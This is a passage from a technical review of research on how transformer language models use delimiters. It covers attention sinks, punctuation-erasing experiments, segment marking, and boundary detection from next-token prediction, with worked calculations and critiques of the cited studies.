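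Instruction training could also have contributed. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 8B to work with the restriction. The base model, which has had only next-token training, needed 500 steps, while the instruction-trained model needed 200. The researchers infer that the instruction-trained model was already better suited to relying on separators. If so, some of what its separators hold may come from instruction training rather than next-token prediction.

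Retraining closes any remaining gap. After fine-tuning, the base model with separators scored 56.0% on GSM8K, compared with 54.4% for the original with full attention. Chen and colleagues also trained a small model, Pythia-160M, under the restriction from the start. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the version with 128 neighbours reached 33.2% accuracy using 32% of the memory of the ordinary version, which reached 33.3%.

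These results show that a model can learn to condense text into separators when it can't attend to distant sentences, since it has to store what it needs from them somewhere it can still reach. Ordinary models don't have this restriction, so the results don't show that they do the same. The only evidence about ordinary models comes from the tests without retraining.

### Erasing and swapping punctuation

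Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, changed what punctuation tokens carry inside GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. The prompts gave facts and rules and then asked a question, as in "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", which the models had to answer with true, false or unknown.

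One experiment set the residual stream at every full stop and question mark to zero after a given layer. Punctuation counted as necessary at that layer if accuracy collapsed. A reverse test erased every token except the punctuation, which counted as sufficient if accuracy held up.

In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of the 12 layers. In DeepSeek, this was true of only one of the 24 layers. In Gemma, which answered 96% of questions correctly before any erasing, punctuation was sufficient in three layers but necessary in none of them.

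The GPT-2 result is less striking when the question mark is considered separately from the full stops. In the last five layers, accuracy stayed high when only the question mark was kept and collapsed when only the question mark was erased. But the question mark is also the last token of the prompt, where a model with a causal mask usually gives its answer. If these classifiers worked that way, erasing the last token in a late layer would ruin the answer even if that token were a noun. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't run the same test on tokens other than punctuation.

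Full stops were necessary in the first five layers of GPT-2 but weren't sufficient there. This is better evidence that they carry information, since they are in the middle of the prompt. But erasing a token's whole residual stream puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, and such states are hard to interpret. In one early layer, for example, GPT-2 did well when it had only the question mark, but badly when it had everything except the full stops. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens dilute the question mark, and accuracy did fall gradually as they restored more of those tokens.

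Swapping avoids some of these problems because the replacement comes from a real prompt. Chauhan and colleagues used two prompts, one beginning "Dave is nice." and the other "Ben is purple." They replaced the residual stream at the first full stop of the Dave prompt with the one from the Ben prompt, then asked the model whether Ben is purple. A model that answers yes must have got the information from the full stop, since the text before the question mentions only Dave.

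In DeepSeek, answers followed the transplanted sentence in just over 20% of cases at most layers and about 60% at layer 4. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, while Gemma's answers hardly changed. Swapping the words of the sentence also stopped having much effect at about this layer in GPT-2 and DeepSeek. The sentence's content seems to move from its words to its full stop in the early layers, and later layers then read it from somewhere else. Of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing that a delimiter holds a summary.

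But these models also had extra training on the task. Each fact or rule in this dataset is a short sentence ending in a full stop, so a model could well learn to store facts at the full stops even if next-token training had not taught it to. Chauhan and colleagues retrained all of GPT-2's weights, but for DeepSeek and Gemma they trained only small additions to the weights. Fine-tuning could therefore change GPT-2's use of punctuation more, which may partly explain why GPT-2 depends on punctuation most. This difference in method can't explain the contrast between DeepSeek and Gemma.

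Chauhan and colleagues cite related work by Tigges and colleagues (2023), who found that information about a text's sentiment collects at its punctuation, and by Razzhigaev and colleagues (2025), who linked punctuation to how well models retain context. The sentiment finding is relevant to Cho and colleagues' prompts, because a full stop at the end of a film review could already hold much of the information the model needs to classify the review.

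### Adding delimiters

If delimiters help a model organise what it reads, adding more of them might improve its answers. In *Think in Sentences*, Liu, Li and Xu (2026) put an artificial marker, "<seg>", after every sentence in a prompt's worked examples and question. The models copied the pattern in their own answers without retraining.

Across four models and four tests, accuracy rose in 14 of 16 comparisons. The largest gain was on DROP, a reading comprehension test, where Qwen2-7B rose from 38.1% to 50.6%. The same model rose from 73.9% to 81.7% on GSM8K. Larger models generally gained less, and DeepSeek-V3 rose by only 0.3 points on GSM8K. Accuracy fell in the other two comparisons, by 0.34 points for Llama 3 8B on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, and by 0.24 points for Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU.

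Liu and colleagues found that markers raised accuracy more at sentence ends than at random positions or regular intervals. The same number of markers placed at random raised accuracy only slightly. Markers after every four or eight tokens lowered it, and markers every 32 to 64 tokens, about the length of a sentence in these tests, worked better.

The models can therefore use a boundary that is marked for them. This is little evidence of how they use ordinary punctuation, which was already in the prompts. If a full stop marked the end of a sentence as effectively as "<seg>" does, the extra marker should have been redundant. One explanation is that full stops are ambiguous, since they also appear in decimals and abbreviations. Another is that the marker gives the model an extra position at a useful point in the text, where it can gather information before continuing.

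Fine-tuning results favour the second explanation to some extent. Liu and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3 8B on text with sentence markers and another with ten "pause" tokens, which add computation without marking any boundary. The version with sentence markers beat ordinary fine-tuning on all seven tests, but the version with pauses beat both on three of them, including GSM8K, where it scored 75.4% against 74.9% for sentence markers. On MMLU and another test of knowledge, the version with pauses did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, so the two kinds of token don't have quite the same effect.

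The benefit also depended on the model writing out its reasoning. On MMLU, the version with sentence markers scored 1.1 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning when it reasoned before answering, but 0.7 points lower when Liu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead. If markers helped the model read the question, both scores should have risen. The markers seem to help more with organising the model's own text than with reading the question.

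Liu and colleagues also found that the last token of a sentence attends more to the added markers than to ordinary punctuation. They interpret the markers as anchors that guide the flow of information. But the same pattern would appear if this attention were a no-op. Measuring the lengths of the markers' value vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for BERT, would help decide between the two explanations.

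### How more than one reading can be right

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different tokens in different models. The gradient and length tests concern BERT's separator, while the swapping test concerns full stops in fine-tuned GPT-2 and DeepSeek models. The separator can carry almost nothing in BERT while a full stop carries a whole fact in DeepSeek. Gemma solves the same problems without storing facts in this way.

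A single delimiter can also serve as a summary for one head and a no-op for another, because each head has its own value matrix. Suppose a newline's residual stream records that the review before it was negative. One head's value matrix may copy this record to every token that attends to the newline, while another head's may map the whole vector close to zero. Swapping the newline's residual stream would reveal the summary, and measuring the second head's value vector at the newline would reveal the no-op.

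A single head can also behave differently from one reading token to the next. BERT's verb-finding head is useful when the reading token is a direct object, but does little for most other words. Any test that averages over reading tokens will mix the two cases. If a head does little for 95% of tokens, its average gradient and average contribution will both be small, even if it matters a great deal for the other 5%.

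None of these experiments was designed to separate a summary from a segment mark, but repeating an example in a prompt could do so. If the first and third examples are identical, their summaries should be much the same, so a later layer could not use them to tell the examples apart. Their segment marks would have to differ, because the two examples are different segments. Researchers could compare what a head collects from the newline after each example, allowing for the extra text before the later one.

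## How attention to a delimiter can mark a segment

Cho and colleagues suggest that early heads mark segments by attending to delimiters. If a newline separates each example in a prompt from the next, every word in the third example has two newlines before it, and every word in the fourth has three. If a head's output depended on the number of preceding newlines, the representations of words in the same example would become more alike, and later layers could use that similarity to tell the examples apart. Cho and colleagues call this delimiter-based positional encoding, and it would give a word's position in segments instead of tokens.

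Two of their measurements on Llama 3 70B fit this idea. In one, they placed texts after different numbers of examples and compared the layer 24 residual streams at the forerunner token. The residual streams were more similar when the numbers of preceding examples were close, even if the texts differed. But each extra example adds words and a label as well as delimiters, so ordinary positional encoding or the longer context could produce the same pattern.

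In the other measurement, Cho and colleagues compared Llama's vectors with those of BGE M3, a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. For each of 512 texts, they found the 64 most similar texts according to each model and calculated the overlap, which would be 12.5% by chance. The overlap rose as they added examples to the prompt. If Llama had been mixing earlier examples into its encoding of the current text, the overlap should have fallen, so they infer that it separates the examples correctly. A head that simply favoured recent tokens could also keep most of the earlier text out of the encoding.

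### Counting with an average

There is a difficulty with the proposal, because attention averages and doesn't count. Suppose a head can attend to *m* newlines, gives them equal scores and ignores everything else. Each newline gets a weight of 1/*m*. If they all have the same value vector *v*, the output is

$$o=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1}{m}\,v=v$$

The head adds *v* whether there is one newline or forty. Newlines have identical value vectors in the first layer of Llama 3, even with its positional encoding, which rotates only queries and keys. Such a head could separate the first example, which has no newline before it, from the others, but not the second from the third.

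The count becomes readable if something else competes for the attention. The following calculation is an illustration and doesn't describe a measured head. Suppose the first token of the text has the same score as each newline and a different value vector, *u*. Then

$$o=\frac{m}{m+1}\,v+\frac{1}{m+1}\,u$$

and the newlines' share of the attention grows with their number. A prompt with four examples and a final review would get the marks in the third column below. The last column shows what happens if the first token pulls four times as hard as a newline, which changes the share to *m*/(*m* + 4).

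| Part of the prompt | Newlines before it | Newlines' share, equal scores | Newlines' share, stronger first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second example | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Third example | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Fourth example | 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Final review | 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With equal scores, the marks get closer together towards the end. The second example's mark is 0.50 away from the first's, but the final review's mark is only 0.05 away from the fourth example's. A higher score for the first token spaces the marks more evenly, and in most decoder models the first token draws a lot of attention.

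A later head could use these marks to stay inside the current segment. The causal mask would make this fairly easy, because a word's own segment always has the highest mark among the positions it can attend to, so the head only needs scores that rise with the mark. Giving a word in the final review 20 times the weight of a word in the fourth example requires a score difference of about 3. The head would have to multiply the mark by 60 in the case with equal scores, or by 42 in the case with the stronger first token. Separating the first two examples by the same ratio would only require multiplying by 6 or 15, respectively.

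Large multipliers also amplify errors. If the first head puts a varying amount of attention on ordinary words, the marks within one segment will vary too, and a variation of 0.05 would be enough to confuse the last two segments in the equal-score case. Unequal scores among the newlines can also make segments hard to distinguish. If each newline gets half as much attention as the one after it, and the most recent gets as much as the first token, the newlines' combined share of attention is almost the same for three newlines as for four. The shares for one to four newlines are 0.50, 0.60, 0.64 and 0.65.

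Crowded segment marks would fit a known weakness of in-context learning, in which examples near the end of the prompt influence the answer most. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of nearby positions. The heads that retrieve an answer attend to label tokens whose vectors resemble the one at the final forerunner token. If each vector also contains a segment mark, the similar marks of recent examples make them appear more relevant than they are.

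Delimiters can also mark segments if their own vectors differ. The second newline can attend to the first, but the first has no earlier newline to attend to, so their residual streams can differ after a single layer. A head in a later layer could then put all its weight on the nearest newline and copy that newline's mark to every word in the segment. This head wouldn't need to count anything, and the distance to older newlines wouldn't matter. The newlines could also differ because each holds a summary of a different example, but these marks wouldn't separate two identical examples.

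### Catch, tag and release

*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) describes a mechanism of this second kind, called "catch, tag, and release" after the way biologists track fish. The words after a separator are caught when they put most of their attention on it. The head then adds a common vector, the tag, to each of these words. The words keep the tag in their residual streams, and a head in a deeper layer can use it to select them.

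Zhang and colleagues want to explain why sinks form in the middle of a text. They accept that the first token may work as a bias or an off switch. But a bias should not depend on the text, and one sink would be enough to hold a head's spare attention.

To show that the mechanism can work, they built a small transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. Its input is a list of numbers containing one separator, and its task is to average the numbers after the separator. Each token starts as a vector with two entries, the number and the tag. A number *x* starts as (*x*, −1) and the separator as (0, −*s*), where *s* is the strength of the tag.

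In the first layer, the attention score is the dot product of the two tokens' vectors. A number attending to the separator gets a score of *s*, while two numbers $x_i$ and $x_j$ get a score of $x_i x_j + 1$. When *s* is large, the numbers after the separator attend almost entirely to it. The value matrix discards the first entry and flips the sign of the second, so the separator passes (0, *s*) to these numbers, which tags them. Numbers before the separator can't attend to it, so they remain untagged. In the second layer, the last token attends to the tokens with the largest tags and averages their first entries.

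The theorem says that with the weights set in this way, the output approaches the right average as *s* grows:

$$f(x)\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t+1}^{T}x_i\qquad\text{as } s\to\infty$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens and *t* is the position of the separator. The result holds for any numbers and any *t*.

An example input is 0.4, −0.2, separator, 0.1, 0.3, with a tag strength of 10. In the theorem, the second layer has two free settings. With the simplest choice of these settings, the layer's score for two tokens is the product of their tags.

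| Token | Starting vector | After the first layer | Weight in the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (0.4, −1) | (0.4, 0) | 0 |
| −0.2 | (−0.2, −1) | (−0.2, 0) | 0 |
| Separator | (0, −10) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0.1 | (0.1, −1) | (0.1, 8.997) | 0.503 |
| 0.3 | (0.3, −1) | (0.3, 8.995) | 0.497 |

The output is 0.503 × 0.1 + 0.497 × 0.3, or 0.199. The correct answer is 0.20, and the average of all four numbers is 0.15. The zeros in the last column are rounded, but the true weights are too small to affect the result. A weak tag doesn't work. With a strength of 2, the later numbers put less than half their attention on the separator, the second layer hardly distinguishes tagged from untagged tokens, and the output is 0.13.

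The construction only separates numbers before the separator from numbers after it. If the list had a second, identical separator, the numbers after it would split their attention between the two separators and receive the same tag as the numbers between them. The output would be the average of everything after the first separator. A prompt with four newlines would have the same counting problem. To tell several segments apart, the mechanism needs separators with different vectors.

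### Is the mechanism necessary?

*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* claims in its abstract and conclusion to prove that simple tasks such as averaging "necessitate" catch, tag and release. Its theorem proves only that the mechanism is sufficient, because it starts from chosen weights and shows that they solve the task. A proof of necessity would have to show that no weights can solve the task without the mechanism.

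Another solution is easy to find in a transformer with feed-forward networks, such as Llama. A head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can attend to, and only the separator has a non-zero value, equal to 1. In the five-token example, the head's output is 1/4 at 0.1, 1/5 at 0.3, and zero at the two numbers before the separator. A feed-forward network can turn any output of 1/5 or more into the same tag, and a later head can select the numbers with that tag. Longer lists need a lower cut-off, but the method works up to any fixed length. This solution still tags the numbers after the separator, but no token gets more than an even share of the attention.

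Zhang and colleagues revised the work in September 2025 under the title *Attention Sinks*. They removed the claim of necessity from the abstract, which now describes a minimal problem that the mechanism can solve and in which it emerges through training.

### Tags in Phi-3 Medium

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft language model. In head 6 of layer 3, two tokens in the prompt acted as sinks for the tokens after them. The researchers coloured each token according to the head's output at that token, using the directions in which the outputs varied most. Tokens that attended to the same sink had similar colours, so Phi-3, unlike the constructed model, gives different tags to tokens that attend to different sinks.

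A similar grouping appeared in the residual stream at layer 17. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model used the tags, but a tag can stay in the residual stream without any later head reading it, so the result shows at most that the grouping lasted for 14 layers. Deeper layers could also group neighbouring words just because they tend to share a topic. To help settle this, one could subtract the tag at layer 3 and check whether the groups at layer 17 disappear.

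The revised abstract adds that probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors, can extract meaningful information from the tags, such as whether a statement is true. A tag like that partly summarizes a segment as well as marking it, so two true statements in a row might get much the same tag.

### What happens to the examples after pruning

To test whether the model needs the mechanism, Zhang and colleagues compressed Phi-3 Medium by 50% with three pruning methods. Pruning sets weights to zero to make a network smaller. One method, OATS, which Zhang and Papyan had developed earlier, keeps a low-rank part of each weight matrix as well as the individual weights that survive. A low-rank matrix can write to only a few directions, which is enough for a tag because a tag needs only one. The other two methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, don't prioritize low-rank structure.

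Attention maps suggested that the low-rank part helps preserve attention sinks. In one head in layer 36, a sink survived OATS but disappeared under Wanda and SparseGPT. In one head in layer 2, the sinks survived OATS but disappeared when the researchers also removed that layer's low-rank part.

They then tested the three pruned models on MMLU with zero to five worked examples in the prompt. With no examples, the three scored about the same. Their scores diverged with more examples, and the SparseGPT model didn't improve. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models without intact sinks had trouble telling the examples apart.

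The widening gap is more informative than a single score because it shows that the methods differ in how well they preserve the model's ability to use examples. But pruning at this level alters every layer of the network. Using an example also requires heads that match it to the question and copy from it, and OATS may preserve those heads better for reasons unrelated to tags. Prompts with five examples are also longer, so small errors can build up over more tokens. Losing the attention sink at the first token could also do damage, regardless of what happens to the separators.

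A narrower test would leave the weights unchanged and only remove the tag from the words of one example, or replace it with the tag from another. If the model then treated the two examples as one, or paired a question with the wrong answer, the change to the tag would very likely be the cause. The layer 2 experiment came closer to this test than the comparison of pruning methods did, because it changed only one layer, but Zhang and colleagues used it to examine attention maps rather than the model's accuracy.

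### Drawing attention away from earlier text

A separator might also isolate a segment without marking anything, by taking attention that would otherwise go to earlier text. In *SepSeq*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this argument about long lists of numbers. After every *k*-th number, they replace the ordinary delimiter, such as a space, with a newline. The prompt stays the same length, and the model needs no further training.

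The argument assumes that a newline attracts more attention than a space or comma. Attention weights share a common denominator, so a token that raises the denominator lowers every other token's weight. Suppose a number can attend to ten numbers before the separator and ten after it, each contributing 1 to the denominator. If the separator is a space that also contributes 1, the ten earlier numbers receive 10/21 of the attention, or 48%. If it is a newline that contributes 20, they receive 10/40, or 25%.

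The inequality holds when the other scores stay the same, but it doesn't explain why attention would become local. Attention to the ten numbers after the newline also falls, from 48% to 25%. The head attends more to the newline and still divides the rest of its attention equally between the two segments. Sun and colleagues' theorem covers only the earlier segment, so it doesn't include the drop in the later one.

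Their measurements do suggest that newlines have a further effect. In ten trials with random prompts, newlines drew more attention than ordinary delimiters, and attention across segments fell. In one example, the model had to count the 1s in a list of nine digits. Its attention was spread over the whole list when spaces separated the digits, but focused on single segments when a newline followed every fourth digit. The shared denominator can't produce that focus in a single head. But replacing a space with a newline also changes the residual streams of all later tokens, so heads in deeper layers could be responding to segment marks like those that Cho and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues describe.

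Across nine models, SepSeq raised accuracy by a relative 35.6% on average. Sun and colleagues replaced delimiters without adding any, so the gain can't come from extra positions for computation, which could explain the effect of the sentence markers that Liu and colleagues added. The gain could still have a cause other than attention. Several of the tasks ask for the position of a number in a list of up to 512, and rows of equal length make the position easier to work out. If every row has ten numbers, the third number in the fifth row is number 43.

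### Measuring the distance from the last newline

The best evidence that a model uses what its heads compute from delimiters comes from a different task. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line. Many texts in a model's training data have a fixed line width, so the model can predict newlines better if it knows how many characters are in the current line. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

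Some first-layer heads attend to the last newline less and less as the line gets longer. One such head gives a rough count of tokens, but the model needs a count of characters. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model adds up information about token lengths, with many heads each supplying part of the result. They averaged the layer 2 residual streams for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart in less space than a straight line, which would have to crowd them together or be very long. Several heads that divide their attention differently between the newlines and the first token might solve the crowding of segment marks in a similar way, though this is speculation.

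Later heads compare the character count with the line width, which the model estimates from the lengths of earlier lines. The model represents both quantities on similar curves. A head's query and key matrices rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the attention score is highest when the count and the width differ by a particular number of characters. Together, heads with different offsets estimate how much room is left on the line. The model then compares this with the length of the word it is about to write.

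Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the model's internal character count. In a prompt that ended 42 characters into a line, they replaced the average vector for that count with the average for another, in three early layers and at the last two tokens. Changing only the six dimensions altered whether Claude broke the line. They also found character sequences that disrupt the estimate by interfering with the attention of particular heads.

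These interventions show that later layers use a quantity that heads compute with the help of a delimiter. Attention maps and clusters of similar vectors can't show this. But the quantity is only the distance from the last newline, so it doesn't identify which line a word is in. Researchers could use the same method to test for segment marks by averaging the residual streams of words in the second example across many prompts, doing the same for the third example, and swapping the two averages.

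In another test, Gurnee and colleagues set the dimensions that carry the count to zero in one early layer. The loss rose sharply where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere, so Claude seems to use this count almost entirely for breaking lines. Removing a mark that separated the examples in a prompt should do more damage to the labels the model predicts from them.

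## Why predicting the next token rewards finding boundaries

Cho and colleagues state only "as an assumption" that next-token training rewards segmentation, and they don't explain why segments should matter for prediction.

One possible reason is that the best clues to the next token often change at a boundary. In a prompt made of film reviews, the phrase "warm and funny" helps predict the rest of its own review much more than the next one. A model that can locate the start of the current review can rely more on the words since then than on earlier ones. Better predictions lower its loss, so training should favour weights that make the boundary available.

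### How much a boundary is worth

A small invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a text consists of two-symbol segments with no delimiter between them, and every symbol is *a* or *b*. Each segment has one of two hidden types, which are equally likely, and its type is independent of the previous segment's. In one type, each symbol is *a* with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.1. A predictor is given only the previous symbol and assigns probabilities to the next one. Its next-token loss in bits is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the symbol that came next.

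Two symbols in the same segment match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Two symbols on either side of a boundary match with probability 0.5, because the types are independent. A predictor that knows whether a boundary intervenes can use the right probability each time. Its average cost is

$$\tfrac12 h(0.5)+\tfrac12 h(0.82)=\tfrac12(1.000+0.680)=0.840\ \text{bits},$$

where $h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a choice between two outcomes. A predictor that doesn't know must use a single probability for both cases. The best choice is the average of 0.82 and 0.5, which is 0.66, and its cost is $h(0.66)=0.925$ bits.

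| Symbol to predict | Cost if the boundary is known | Cost if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| First in its segment | 1.000 | 1.078 |
| Second in its segment | 0.680 | 0.772 |
| Average | 0.840 | 0.925 |

Boundary information saves 0.085 bits per symbol, or about 9%. Some of the saving comes at the start of a segment, where the uninformed predictor assigns too much probability to a match. The rest comes at the second symbol, where it gives too little weight to the previous symbol.

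Extra information never makes an ideal predictor worse, so almost any fact about a text would save some bits. The size of the saving matters, and it depends on how much neighbouring segments differ. If each segment kept the previous segment's type nine times out of ten, knowing the boundary would save only 0.004 bits. Neighbouring sentences in ordinary prose tend to share a topic, so knowing where sentences end may often save little.

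The boundaries in a prompt are sharper. Abernethy, Marinov and colleagues point out in *A Mechanism for Sample-Efficient In-Context Learning for Sparse Retrieval Tasks* (2023) that a prompt joins unrelated inputs and their outputs, which a model seldom sees in training. A model that segments prompts well has therefore probably learned to do so from other kinds of text, such as lists and dialogue.

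### From predictions to boundaries

Linguists used predictions to find boundaries long before transformers existed. In 1955 Zellig Harris proposed that words and morphemes (the smallest units of meaning) end where the number of possible next phonemes peaks. Phonemes are the sounds that distinguish one word from another. *音素から形態素へ* ("From phonemes to morphemes"), by 田中 and 靳, illustrates the method with the sentence "He is clever". Harris would count the phonemes that can follow /h/, as in "hot coffee" or "How are you", then those that can follow /hi/, and so on through the sentence. He had no large collection of texts to search, so he asked people for utterances that began with each string and counted by hand.

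A count treats rare and common continuations alike. If ten phonemes can follow a string but one follows it 99% of the time, the count is high even though the next phoneme is almost certain. Later work used probabilities instead. In 1996 Saffran and co-authors showed that eight-month-old infants use statistics of this kind to segment speech. *A Statistical Model for Word Discovery in Transcribed Speech* (Venkataraman, 2001) describes the rule their work suggests, that a boundary falls between two syllables if the second is surprising given the first. In "happy garden", "py" is likely to follow "hap", but "gar" is only one of many syllables that could follow "py".

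Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, found the same pattern in a neural network trained only to predict the next letter. A program generated 200 sentences from a vocabulary of 15 words, and Elman joined them into one stream of 4,963 letters with no gaps between words or sentences. The network had 20 hidden units and another 20 units that carried its previous state forward. After ten passes through the stream, its error was high at the start of each word and fell as the word went on.

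Elman noted that the error was a graded signal, so it left some boundaries ambiguous, such as whether "they" should end before the *y*. The error could also make a frequent phrase look like a single word. He concluded only that the letters contain a cue to word boundaries and that a simple network can extract it.

However, a rise in error doesn't show that a network can locate the boundaries. In the example with two-symbol segments, the uninformed predictor's error is also higher on first symbols (1.078 bits) than on second ones (0.772), although it can't tell them apart, because first symbols are harder to predict. A change in the prediction before the next symbol arrives is better evidence. The informed predictor's uncertainty rises from 0.680 bits within a segment to 1 bit at a boundary, while the uninformed predictor's stays at 0.925.

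### Word boundaries in phoneme models

In *BabyLM's First Words*, Goriely and Buttery (2025) tested both kinds of signal in transformers. They trained small GPT-2 models on phoneme transcriptions of child-centred speech in 31 languages, with each phoneme as one token. They removed the word boundaries but kept a token that marks the end of each utterance. The smallest models had 400,000 parameters and about 20,000 words of training data each. The largest had 19 million parameters and about 5 million words of English training data.

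At every phoneme they calculated four cues from the model's predictions:

- the entropy of the prediction for the next phoneme
- the loss on the phoneme that came
- that phoneme's rank among the model's guesses
- the probability that the utterance would end there

Goriely and Buttery then placed word boundaries wherever a cue peaked, wherever it exceeded a threshold, or wherever it rose by more than a set amount. The last two methods each require one learned number, so they aren't fully unsupervised. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of placed boundaries that are correct with the share of true boundaries found. For each model, they reported the best of the twelve combinations.

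The trained models scored significantly higher than untrained ones in every language. This comparison is needed because random boundaries can score well when words are short. Untrained models scored from 20 in Quechua, where words average 6.2 phonemes, to 55 in Cantonese, where they average 2.4, so scores for different languages can't be compared directly.

The probability of an utterance ending was the best cue more often than the other three combined. It was best in 17 of the 31 languages for the smallest models, and in 8 of 11 for the second-largest. This makes sense because an utterance can end only where a word ends. A model that learns which sounds tend to come before the end of an utterance will also assign a high probability to an ending after many words in the middle of an utterance.

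The clearest signal of word boundaries came from predicting a delimiter. This links next-token training to finding boundaries more directly than the argument from changing clues does, since a model also lowers its loss by knowing where the next delimiter could come. To predict delimiters well, a model needs to recognise where a unit could end, but it doesn't necessarily need to look back at earlier delimiters.

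Goriely and Buttery also trained linear probes to predict from the model's final-layer vector whether a phoneme ends a word. They balanced the two classes and tested the probes on words absent from the probes' training set. In every language, the probes were more accurate than probes on untrained models. Accuracy rose as the models' training data grew from about 20,000 words to about 180,000, then changed little.

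The chance score for such a probe isn't always the 50% that earlier work assumed. Probes on untrained models scored 51% in French and 68% in Italian. Four vowels end 84% of Italian words, so identifying the phoneme is already a useful clue. GPT-2 also computes its next-token scores from its final layer with a linear map, so a linear probe on that layer can pick up the model's score for the end of an utterance. The probe and the best cue may therefore measure much the same thing.

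Word boundaries are also very different from the boundaries between examples in a prompt. Words repeat constantly, so a model can learn their sounds, whereas the next review in a prompt may be entirely new. A probe on the final layer also can't show which heads supplied the information, or whether any head attended to a delimiter.

### Whether marking the boundaries helps

If boundaries improve prediction, models might do better when the text marks them. Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues (2022) compared models trained with and without word boundaries in *Are word boundaries useful for unsupervised language learning?*, using about 9 million words of audiobook transcripts. The models were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text one unit at a time and carry a memory forward. The researchers tested them on distinguishing real words from invented ones, preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical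 ones, and judging how similar two words are in meaning.

Nguyen and colleagues report that losing the boundaries costs 2% to 28%, depending on the test. The larger figures compare the best models in each group, and a model with boundaries can use whole words as its units. The effect of the boundary mark alone is easier to see in models that read the same characters or phonemes with and without a space between words:

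| Units | Space between words | Real words (%) | Grammar (%) | Word similarity (correlation × 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | Yes | 93.8 | 63.0 | 2.7 |
| Characters | No | 93.7 | 60.6 | 2.5 |
| Phonemes | Yes | 90.9 | 62.8 | 2.8 |
| Phonemes | No | 90.5 | 61.3 | 7.2 |

Including spaces adds at most 2.4 points, and phoneme models did better on word similarity without them. Perhaps boundaries matter little for these tests, or the models find most of them without spaces. Misplaced spaces did more harm than missing ones. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted spaces with an imperfect segmentation program, the character model fell to 84.8% on real words and 55.9% on grammar, below the model with no spaces.

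These tests don't measure next-token loss, the quantity that matters for Cho and colleagues' argument. Nguyen and colleagues avoided it because the usual measures of prediction error aren't comparable between models with very different units. A direct test would compare the loss on the same letters in both versions of a text, leaving out the loss on the spaces.

### Choosing delimiters by likelihood

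In a prompt, the model also has to work out which tokens are acting as delimiters. Abernethy and colleagues give the example of a list of Shakespeare quotations, each followed by a slash, the name of the play and a semicolon. The quotations contain commas, colons and dashes, so there are several ways to divide the list.

Their solution is to choose the division whose pieces look most like natural text. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the model learned in training to give to a stretch of text. For a candidate pair of delimiters σ, one separating inputs from labels and the other separating examples, the prompt *z* breaks into inputs $x_i$, labels $y_i$ and a final input $x_*$. The score of the pair is

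$$p_\sigma(z)=p_0(x_*)\prod_{i=1}^{k}p_0(x_i)\,p_0(y_i).$$

Splitting the text at the slash and semicolon gives complete quotations and the names of plays. If it is split at the colon and dash instead, one piece runs from the end of a quotation through the word "Hamlet" into the start of the next quotation. Training text rarely contains such a sequence, so that piece gets a low probability, which makes the colon and dash the less likely pair of separators.

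Abernethy and colleagues prove that a transformer can make this choice with a fixed number of layers and one head for each candidate pair. The first two layers find the nearest occurrence of each delimiter before every token. Later layers add up the log probabilities of the pieces, and feed-forward networks pick the pair with the highest total. The construction assumes the transformer already has a component that can evaluate these probabilities.

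This is the closest theoretical match to what Cho and colleagues describe, since many heads attend to delimiters to segment text. It would also explain why there are so many of these heads. Ten candidate delimiters make 90 ordered pairs, while each layer of Llama 3 70B has 64 heads. But most of those heads would be testing wrong pairs, and they would attend to different punctuation marks depending on the pair. Heads that all attend to the same newlines and colons would be harder to explain this way.

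The accompanying guarantee also doesn't reach prompts as short as Cho and colleagues'. It says that the choice is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples satisfies

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{16\,(\log\frac1\nu)^2\,\log\frac{|V|}{\delta}}{c^2}.$$

Here |*V*| is the number of possible delimiters, *c* is the average advantage in log probability that the right pair has on each example, and ν is the lowest probability that a wrong pair can give to an example. Since no probability exceeds 1, *c* can't be larger than log(1/ν), so the bound is always at least 16 log(|*V*|/δ). With ten delimiters and a 5% chance of error, that is about 85 examples, compared with four in Cho and colleagues' standard prompt. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so a model may well succeed with fewer examples, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

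Abernethy and colleagues set the weights of this transformer by hand. Their result shows that knowledge gained from next-token prediction is enough to segment a prompt, given the right circuit, but not that training builds the circuit.

### From useful information to attention heads

The training argument gives a good reason to expect boundary information somewhere in a language model, but a weaker reason to expect many heads that attend to delimiters.

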